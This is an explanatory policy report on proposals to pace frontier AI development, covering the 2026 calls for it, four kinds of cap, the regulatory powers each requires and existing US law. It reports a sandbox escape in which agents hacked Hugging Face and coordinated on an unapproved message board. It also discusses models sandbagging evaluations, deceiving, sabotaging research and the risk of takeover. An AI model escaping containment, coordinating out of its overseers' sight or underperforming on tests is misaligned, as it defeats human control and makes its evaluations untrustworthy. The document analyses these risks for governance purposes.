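# Creating and Empowering the Bodies That Would Pace AI Development

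## What a pacing regime is and who has asked for one

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop AI systems above a given capability, without necessarily stopping development. A pacing regime consists of a limit, called a cap, and an institution that sets the cap, checks that developers keep to it and acts when they do not. This institution, called a pacing body, could be a government agency, a private organisation or a mixture of the two. As of December 2026, no US statute gives any agency this job, although many employees and several chief executives of the leading AI companies asked for something like it in the second half of the year.

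Compute is the computing power a company uses to train, test and run its models. Much the same chips can train a new model or serve an existing one to customers (known as inference), so how a company divides its compute affects how soon its next model arrives. A frontier developer is a company building the most capable general-purpose models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI competing against them.

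Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, split this work into two abilities: software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. If models become good at both, each generation could speed up work on the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and fear of it motivates most of the 2026 calls for pacing.

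People who favour pacing define it differently, and can disagree about whether any training run should stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. This includes a temporary pause, which the paper lists as its simplest option. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that pacing does not mean halting training. IFP calls the word vague and proposes a narrower version, which would set thresholds for the automated research likely to pose severe risks. When a company crossed one, the policy would push its compute and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today under this version.

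### How the demand arose in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. As Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI had lowered the guardrails on several models, including one it had not released, to measure how well they could hack. The models were working in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, but they exploited a flaw in another vendor's software and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get secret information they could use in the evaluation.

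The first accounts of the attack on Hugging Face suggested that it involved one or two agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found in an independent review that about 700 agents had taken part over six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

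This is strong evidence that a frontier developer could not contain its own agents. It is weaker evidence of hostile intent, since OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation", although the models themselves extended it to a victim outside the test. One can call that autonomous behaviour or negligence. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers the choice irrelevant because the safety problem is real either way.

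On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei. The software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

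The letter asked for tools but did not demand that anyone use them yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributed much of the letter's success to this, since people could sign it without believing it was time to intervene. The 1,300 signatures therefore show support for having the option of a slowdown, but not for a slowdown itself. The companies hedged similarly. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

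On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety also called on the developers to work together. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they described coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter and said that the slowdown should begin. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal with what Amodei called fanatical devotion. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but warns that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition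 might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident showed the disposition, but the future capability is Amodei's extrapolation.

The essay proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would give outside examiners, called embedded evaluators, ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

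Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei, and had already proposed an international standards body for new models. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the phrase commits him to no particular policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from release. Withholding releases would leave automated AI R&D untouched, because developers can run it on models that the public never sees.

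### Testing the letter's claims

IFP's researchers noticed that the July letter contained little argument for its own premises, and examined them one at a time.

Evidence supports the premise that companies are nearing full automation of AI research. The length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every seven months. Anthropic's models were beating people at a task that involved speeding up model training. On an open problem in AI safety, those models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Two researchers are a small comparison group, and much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which knows its own models best but has a stake in how others see them. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. A simple forecast model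 from METR gives a later date, with more than 99 per cent of AI R&D tasks automated by 2032.

The more careful doubters argue that automating AI development would not necessarily accelerate progress. Shortages of data could hold it back. Gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. Full automation might only sustain the present trend. In August, Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new, steeper trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up.

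By September, Amodei was treating the speed-up as a fact and AI's work on its own successors as the main cause. IFP had found only limited evidence on whether automation so far is accelerating AI capabilities in general, and this is the weakest part of the letter's case.

IFP warns that faster research could bring on risks much sooner and reduce human oversight. Its researchers worry about three outcomes. AI could help attackers in fields where defenders cannot prepare in time, especially biology, where existing models can already design working viral genomes. Developers could lose control of their models, as OpenAI briefly did. Or one company could gain power by keeping for itself models far more capable than any the public can use. IFP fairly describes these risks as plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence, and its argument for them is mostly qualitative.

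IFP thinks whether pacing is the right answer depends on how a government does it. Slowing AI has drawbacks, including delayed medical treatments and lost economic growth. Doing nothing is also risky, because a frightened public may demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. One of IFP's tests for any early measure is whether it would build a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

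Amodei asks what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The argument holds only if developers spend the time on safety, which a limit on speed alone does not make them do.

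### The opposition

President Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day of Amodei's essay. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. The next day he called the warnings a hoax. In the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepts that some guardrails are possible but names none. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China, and wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

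David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in a post that if the unreleased models are frightening, companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Sacks also saw a self-interested reason to slow down, since a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability. He said Amodei's plan looked like regulatory capture, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, because established companies would write rules that hold back newer rivals. Amodei's essay lends this charge some support, because it promises frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These commercial interests don't settle whether the risk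 is real, but they are a good reason not to let the developers design the cap by themselves.

An editorial in China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," treating it as a plan to hold China down. That reading has a basis in the text, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while asking it to cooperate. The newspaper also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control, as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China's foreign ministry used milder language. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

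### Voluntary, legal and international pacing

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But a slowdown is hard to sustain. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a standard problem from game theory, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by racing whatever the others do. Companies could try to solve this by agreeing on limits, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but sets no such limits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super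 Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements.

A domestic legal cap would bind every developer in the United States at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. It could apply to compute, capability, the models that companies use for AI research, or assessed risk. Johnson objects that Chinese companies would carry on. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic cap would slow them too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. How much it would slow them depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work, which outsiders can only estimate.

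An international agreement would answer Johnson's objection directly, and the July signatories asked Washington to work towards one, but it is also the hardest to get. Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down while Chinese ones are free to advance, and that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate. According to the Indian Express, he would start with modest steps, such as a joint ban on AI help with biological weapons, and an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is a more ambitious possibility. On this account, a full global pause is unlikely because neither side could easily verify that the other had stopped. The AI Futures Project would start with the domestic cap and extend it abroad later.

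There are many proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses it alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. IFP has made 23 recommendations, one of which would give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It would also let CAISI advise officials and developers directly, though this would not give it the power to limit anything. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered "an early outline" of possible legislation.

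Trump says the government needs no new powers because it already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies. Congress has not told anyone to set a cap using whatever power the government has.

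## Working out which powers a cap requires

Before Congress could give an agency the power to pace AI development, it would have to settle what officials may look at, what they may decide and what they may force a company to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly and compares it with income tax, where someone writes the tax code, someone collects the money and someone audits the returns. People ignore the code if nobody collects the tax, and the auditor needs the code to determine what counts as cheating.

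How much power a cap requires depends on the kind of cap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed four kinds in August 2026 and described how a government might check each one. The group would start with a temporary pause, which takes the least preparation, then move to either minimum compute allocations or an age limit on the models that companies use for research, and eventually to a limit on assessed risk. It calls its proposals tentative and offers most of its numbers as examples.

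### A temporary pause

During a pause, companies could not improve their most capable models, including the ones they had not released. The simplest version would require them to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any chips without a customer idle.

To check a pause, an official must be able to see that no chip is training or improving a model. Cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, as the economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, so a pause is probably the easiest of the four caps to check. Companies could still make progress during a pause by stockpiling training data for use when it ends and by continuing to find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

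As with any cap, an official must also decide which companies the pause covers. Lawmakers have tended to set the threshold by the compute used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set it at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They add that a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute that generated synthetic training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. This suits pacing because a pause has to bind a company's whole operation, including models not known outside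 it.

Ending a pause is harder than starting one, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose compute quadruples in a year. After a one-year pause, the company could follow its old research schedule with an eighth of its compute, where it previously needed half. If it went back to using half, it would move faster than it would have without the pause and make up some of the lost time. The AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. An agency that could order a pause but not set the terms of the restart would have to either keep every company paused or let them all make up lost time at once.

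The powers an official needs to compel companies are simple by comparison. A stop order is a binding instruction to halt a training run, an internal use or a release, and a pause is a stop order addressed to every covered company.

### Minimum compute allocations

Under this cap, companies could keep doing some capability research, meaning work that makes models more powerful, but they would have to reserve most of their compute for other uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70 per cent goes to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research.

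If companies must publish all the results from their safety compute, officials don't have to judge whether the work counts as safety research. They would probably judge wrongly, because most research mixes safety and capability work and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. A company that uses the compute to make its models more powerful pays the whole cost but, because the results are public, shares the benefit with its competitors. The auditor only has to check that the company has published.

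Suppose a company has one million chips. It would have to use 700,000 to serve customers and 250,000 for published safety research, and could use the other 50,000 as it liked. An auditor would have to verify four things.

- The company really has one million chips, counting those it rents and those it keeps abroad. If it hid another 50,000, it could double its capability research.
- The 700,000 chips serve real customers who want the output for themselves. An outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back, and this would look like ordinary customer service. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices, so the auditor needs to see what data the company buys and what it trains on.
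- The company publishes what it does on the 250,000 chips. Some exceptions are necessary, for example code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditor to let them withhold more, and the auditor, who sees the unedited records, would make sure that any capability advance still came out.
- No other chips are doing capability research. What happens on the permitted 50,000 does not matter for this cap.

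A small mistake about how the customer chips are used could mean missing a large breach of the cap. If 5 per cent of them, or 35,000 chips, were secretly doing research, capability research would be 70 per cent larger than the law allows.

Even with perfect auditing, the figure of 50,000 chips understates the research that makes models more powerful, because honest safety work also produces capability advances. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5 per cent of the company's compute. In the example, this adds 50,000 chips and brings the effective capability share to 100,000 chips, or 10 per cent. That is twice what the rule appears to permit, and equivalent to a rule that reserved 90 per cent for customers. The assumption implies that five safety chips do as much for capability as one chip assigned to capability research, but this ratio is a guess. If five safety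 chips did as much as two capability chips, the effective share would be 150,000 chips.

In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so doubling the chips less than doubles the speed. If the company used half its chips for capability research before the rule, it would work at about 32 per cent of its old pace with 50,000 chips and about 45 per cent with an effective 100,000. An official who ignored spillover would therefore expect a considerably bigger slowdown than the rule delivered.

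The example is also far from current practice. Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A 70 per cent customer minimum would more than double the customers' share. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs between research, model development, customers and internal use. If chips move between uses like this, an inspection on one day shows little about the next, so auditors need continuous records. Anthropic also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A company whose training clusters serve customers badly would presumably ask for an exemption.

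Officials would also have to keep adjusting the percentages. If the company's stock of chips doubled in six months, as it does in Gan's scenario, its 5 per cent would grow from 50,000 chips to 100,000 without any breach. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure how capable the models are and change the minimums accordingly. Companies might respond by making their models underperform on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. Auditors could train a model further on AI research tasks to bring out its full ability, and use other AI systems to search the company's work for signs of sandbagging.

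An alternative is to limit the amount of research compute directly. The Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes a hard cap, a progressive tax on research compute used below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop against evasion. A fixed cap does not grow with a company's stock of chips, but officials would still have to separate research from other uses to tax research compute.

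### An age limit on models used for research

The third cap would limit automated AI R&D by letting companies use a model for research only some time after it finishes training. The AI Futures Project's best guess for this delay is nine months. A company could sell a new model to the public at once, so outsiders would be able to use it before the company's own researchers. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

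One advantage of the cap is that it restricts research more when AI improves faster. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. If they improve very fast, the rule slows research a lot. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

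An official has to know when each model finished training. That date can be unclear because developers keep training a model after the main run. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan said that by 2025 this later training used 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute, and they expected the share to rise. Future models might also learn continuously while in use. Someone must decide whether a ten-month-old model that received new training last week counts as old. If it does, a company can bring new abilities into its laboratory by training them into an old model.

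The official must also see what people inside the company use each model for, and separate AI research, such as speeding up the training code, from other work, such as fixing the billing page. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with some practice. *The Closing Window* (2026), on monitoring dangerous models under an international agreement, describes two methods that could help. Monitors can look for prohibited work such as AI R&D, or they can verify that chips run only approved models. Checking an approved list is easier than reading what researchers are doing, provided the company keeps its research on separate chips. But the newest model would be on public sale, and a researcher could use it through an ordinary customer account. Checking the list would not catch this, so auditors would have to look at the work as well.

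The AI Futures Project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the rule, because testing a new model requires using it, and safety researchers and monitoring teams have good reasons to want the best model available. It would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

Anthropic is about to try a much weaker restriction on itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that pushes the frontier forward before using it in research to improve the next generation (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Security and safety teams may use the model during the wait once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. In the law that Amodei proposes, the wait would be 60 to 90 days and an agency could extend it. The trial should show whether staff can separate safety work from capability work in practice,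 but it will show little about how well an outside auditor could check that separation, because Anthropic will be checking its own decisions.

Nine months is more than three times as long as Amodei's wait, but may still be too short. In Gan's scenario, it takes a 21-month lag to delay AI's most advanced milestones by up to a year. In the same model, a lag can also increase the risk of catastrophe, because it adds most of its extra time late on, when the AI models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing in that time, the lag would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for compute minimums that cause the same delay. Gan built the scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

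### A maximum level of risk

The fourth cap would limit danger directly, while the others limit speed, which is only a proxy for danger. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would forbid companies from exceeding a set level of risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month.

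A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per company-month adds up to a large total. The group assumes that three frontier companies spend 18 months, or 54 company-months in all, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At 1 per cent each, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is 0.99 to the power 54, or about 58 per cent. That leaves a 42 per cent risk, close to the 40 per cent that the group thinks is achievable while the United States stays ahead of China. The group estimates a 75 per cent risk at full speed. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

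The result depends heavily on how long the period lasts. The group estimates that development at full speed would take 18 months, and a cap is meant to make it take longer. If the same companies stayed at 1 per cent a month for 30 months, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to about 40 per cent. Gan argues that a monthly ceiling limits total risk only loosely, and suggests limiting it directly with a budget for cumulative risk.

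It also depends on the assessors being right. If they report a risk of 1 per cent per company-month when the truth is 2 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 54 company-months is 34 per cent, not 58. They would have to tell these two risks apart for an event that has never happened. Experience would hardly help them, because 54 company-months without a catastrophe would not be very surprising at either level of risk, and a single catastrophe would come too late to learn from.

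Whoever picks the assessors and their weights in effect sets the cap, because experts' estimates of the risk differ widely. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent with 25 per cent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different periods and do not measure quite the same thing, but they are far enough apart that the choice of assessors could decide the outcome. The AI Futures Project would average the assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.4 per cent and another at 3 per cent. With equal weights the average is 1.7 per cent, and the company must slow down. If the first assessor has four times the weight of the second, the average is 0.92 per cent and the company may carry on.

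The assessors would need to see more than the models, because they would have to judge whether a company has a plan for a training run that turns out more capable than expected, and whether someone has the authority to withdraw a misbehaving internal model and would use that authority. They would also have to report often. At full speed in Gan's scenario, three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, so a quarterly assessment could miss most of it.

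In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Evaluators who could see a company's daily work would be harder to fool, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not yet given them full employee-like access. METR's existing risk report on the developers contains no numerical estimates.

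The argument for a risk cap is that it rewards safety in ways that speed limits don't. A company could move faster by adopting safer but less efficient methods or by paying for better monitoring, and it would have a reason to withdraw a misaligned model instead of just developing the next one more slowly. But a risk cap depends on judgement, so companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could abuse it more easily than any of the other three caps.

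A risk cap also has no natural end date, because it fixes the level of risk and lets the delay depend on how useful safety research turns out to be. With compute minimums, the delay to each advance is roughly fixed and the risk varies instead. In Gan's scenario, a risk cap causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can delay for about a year before China catches up. Congress would have to specify who has the authority to relax the cap.

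### The inventory of powers

Officials would need some combination of six powers to run these caps.

| Power | Temporary pause | Compute minimums | Age limit | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes: all clusters and what they run | Yes: chip counts, contracts, data purchases | Yes: training dates and records of use | Yes, including plans for future models |
| Enter and inspect | Helpful, perhaps not essential | Helpful, perhaps not essential | Yes, continuously | Yes, with employee-level access |
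| Set and revise the number | Only the start, the end and the terms of restart | Yes, as chips and capabilities grow | Optional: a statute could fix nine months | Yes, including the choice and weighting of assessors |
| Grant exceptions | No, unless safety research continues | Yes, for material that companies may withhold | Probably, for testing, safety and monitoring | No: the estimate already credits precautions |
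| Issue a stop order | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, against internal use of a new model | Yes |
| Punish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for misleading assessors |

Every cap requires the power to get information and punish violations, but the need for inspection varies. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify what share of compute goes to customers, if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors inside the companies. Outsiders could check much of the published safety research. An age limit could not be checked in these ways because the evidence is in researchers' daily work.

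Stop orders matter most where a company can't make up for a breach afterwards. If a company breaches its cap by giving customers only 68 per cent of its compute in March, it can give them 72 per cent in April and pay a fine. Neither remedy would help if a model escaped. Amodei's outline for legislation would let officials block training, internal use and release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as more detailed than other large AI companies' proposals. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under a permanent ban, officials wouldn't have a percentage to revise, but they would still have to decide which systems it covered and would need inspections and stop orders to enforce it.

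Lawmakers are most likely to underrate the power to revise the number. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told a California working group that any threshold will eventually become obsolete, because developers find more efficient methods or get more out of a model by letting it run longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise compute thresholds regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less hopeful, since a regulator can keep updating a number that no longer has much to do with danger. Their objection applies most to limits on the compute behind a single model. It applies less to a minimum customer share, because that limits everything the company does, whichever training method it uses.

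According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety than cap compute. He would let a qualified agency such as CAISI set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures. Congress would therefore be letting the agency both issue stop orders and decide when to use them, which would give it more power than a statute that fixed a percentage.

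### IFP's if-then version

IFP's policy would impose nothing until a company's automated research crossed a danger threshold. It would then push compute and staff towards wider use of AI or towards safety, which for IFP includes helping society withstand AI's effects.

Suppose the company with a million chips uses 500,000 for capability research, 50,000 for safety and 450,000 for customers. Compute minimums would require it to reallocate them as soon as the law took effect, while IFP's version would let it carry on until it crossed the threshold. If the agreed response was the same 70/25/5 split, it would then move 450,000 chips out of capability research, 250,000 of them to customers and 200,000 to safety. IFP does not propose this or any other split. It wants CAISI to work out the thresholds and the response in advance, with the companies' help. The guidelines would also cover how much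 human oversight automated research needs and how companies could reallocate resources and stay commercially viable. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to following them, and thinks the planning is the main benefit.

On paper this needs fewer powers than any of the four caps. IFP proposes incentives, such as letting CAISI pay for safety teams' compute, which a government can offer without stop orders or fines. But the government has to know when a company has crossed the threshold, and that depends on internal facts such as how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and how often a person reviews the AI's work. IFP wants companies to publish this kind of information voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for disclosures about risk management. A company near the threshold would have the strongest reason to withhold it. IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies,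 which would help, but only for as long as the companies let them stay.

The incentive must also be worth more to the company than the lead it gives up. If automated research were accelerating, that lead could be worth more than any subsidy Congress is likely to fund. The government would then have to order the reallocation, and would need much the same information, auditors and penalties as it would for compute minimums. It would need these ready beforehand, since IFP worries that capabilities could jump every week or even every day.

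## Checking how far existing law already goes

An official who wants any of these six powers has to find a statute that grants it. A US agency has no general authority to act in the public interest, only the powers Congress gives it. The president has some powers directly from the Constitution, mostly over the military and foreign affairs, but they don't extend to running private companies at home. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back because no statute authorized the seizure.

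No statute mentions frontier training runs or caps on compute, so a government that wanted to pace AI without going to Congress would have to find the power in a law written for something else. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for LawAI, examines whether the government could use such laws to track AI hardware and to license the creation and release of frontier models. It finds that, broadly, the government could not, even though the search deliberately included laws that seemed unlikely to apply. The paper was finished in July 2024, so it does not cover the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency powers.

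### How courts read old laws

Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, but it has to do so in the statute's text. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not say who paid for them on those boats. A law that put examiners inside AI companies without saying who paid them would invite a similar lawsuit.

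Under the major questions doctrine, the US Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress, not vague wording, when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In 2022 it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the agency move the country away from coal power. In 2023 it ruled that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt. In both cases, the law's wording could have supported the government's reading. A binding limit on the whole frontier AI industry would very likely count as a major question too.

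The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Six of the nine justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal, cited the case as proof that the major questions doctrine binds the president and has no exception for foreign affairs. Only three justices supported the part of the opinion that makes those two points. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

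This does little to help a president defending a pacing order. The three dissenters in the tariff case had joined the coal ruling in 2022, and they disagreed with the majority partly over whether the doctrine covers foreign affairs. A limit on what American companies do in American data centres looks domestic. Six justices would probably demand clear authorisation, and the other three would still want the statute's words to support the order.

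Companies could also bring other claims. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) covers administrative law, the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

### The Defense Production Act

Bullock and colleagues put the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 at the top of their list. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term Congress has defined more and more broadly. The act once also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

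Section 705, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", could supply the first item in the inventory, the power to demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to make developers report their training runs, security measures and test results, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics had called that use illegal because the act is about production, not restriction. LawAI thought the argument dubious, but noted that earlier surveys under section 705 had been snapshots of an industry. Auditors checking compute minimums would need continuous records, which is a less tested use of the section.

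Title I comes closest to a cap. It lets the president make companies put certain contracts first, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" he thinks necessary for national defence. LawAI describes two ways to turn this into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order companies that did not meet them to prioritise work that did not involve dangerous models. LawAI considers this use unprecedentedly aggressive, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

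The reader quoted above calls it an inversion, because Congress designed Title I to increase factory production and a cap would limit how much data centres compute. During the pandemic, for example, the government used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators. The act's financial incentives, which come under a different title, also serve to raise output. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), for instance, describes a plan to expand petroleum capacity.

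As a general claim about the act, though, the objection goes too far, because allocating a scarce material to one buyer leaves less for others. In the Korean War, officials used the DPA to ration steel, copper and aluminium, and civilian manufacturers had to cut back. Officials restricted civilian use so that the military could have the metal, not to restrict a material for its own sake.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president must make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs for it without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship. Advanced chips could easily pass the scarcity test. But the government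 would also need a use for the chips, and in a pause it only wants companies to stop using them for research.

Compute minimums fit better, but only in part. The company with a million chips in the earlier example starts with 50,000 of them on safety research. The government could plausibly give it a priority contract for defence-related safety research that needed 250,000 chips. The company could take the additional 200,000 entirely from its customers and leave capability research untouched. To prevent that, the president would have to reserve 700,000 chips for ordinary paying customers and explain why national defence required it. An official could say that slower AI development protects the country from cyberattacks, and government guidance lists such protection among the act's purposes. That might satisfy the broad definition of national defence, but it would not show a defence need for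 the reserved chips.

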